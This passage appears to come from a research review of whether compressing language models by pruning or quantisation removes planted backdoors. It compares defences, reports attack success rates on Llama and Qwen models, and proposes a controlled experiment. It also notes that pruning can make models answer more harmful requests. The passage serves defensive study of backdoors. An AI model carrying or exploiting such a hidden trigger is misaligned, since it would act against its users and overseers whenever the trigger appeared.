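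Like Phan and colleagues' work on classifiers, this approach treats a backdoor as a combination of many weights, which would explain why deleting individual small weights does so little. The success of all three defences is evidence that a defender can weaken a backdoor selectively. But they leave the model at its original size, so their success is not evidence that pruning or quantising a language model makes it safer.

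### Comparisons at equal ability

Neither Li and colleagues nor Iwahana and colleagues measured how well backdoors survive several levels of compression, in models of several sizes, while holding the loss of ability equal. Without such measurements, it is hard to tell whether compression removes a backdoor before damaging the model or only while damaging it. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, generic pruning left a lower attack success rate than quantisation but did far more damage. Milder pruning that lowered the HumanEval score by only two or three points might have removed less of the backdoor than quantisation did.

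*ToxScreen* came closer by comparing how much pruning weakened backdoors with how much it reduced general ability. For larger models, the newer studies report results only for their own defences. Li and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate on a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 57% to 7%, and Iwahana and colleagues also had good results on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

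Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, which may learn backdoors faster. Larger models also compensated less for damage in Gupta and colleagues' tests, so compression could remove more of their ability, more of the backdoor, or both.

A fair test would plant the same backdoor in several sizes of one model family, compress each to several levels and compare attack success rates at points where the models had lost equal ability. It would have to match more than one ability, since Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its conversational skill while losing nearly all of its programming ability. It would also need compressed copies of models without a backdoor, because pruning alone can make a model answer more harmful requests, as Egashira and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B.
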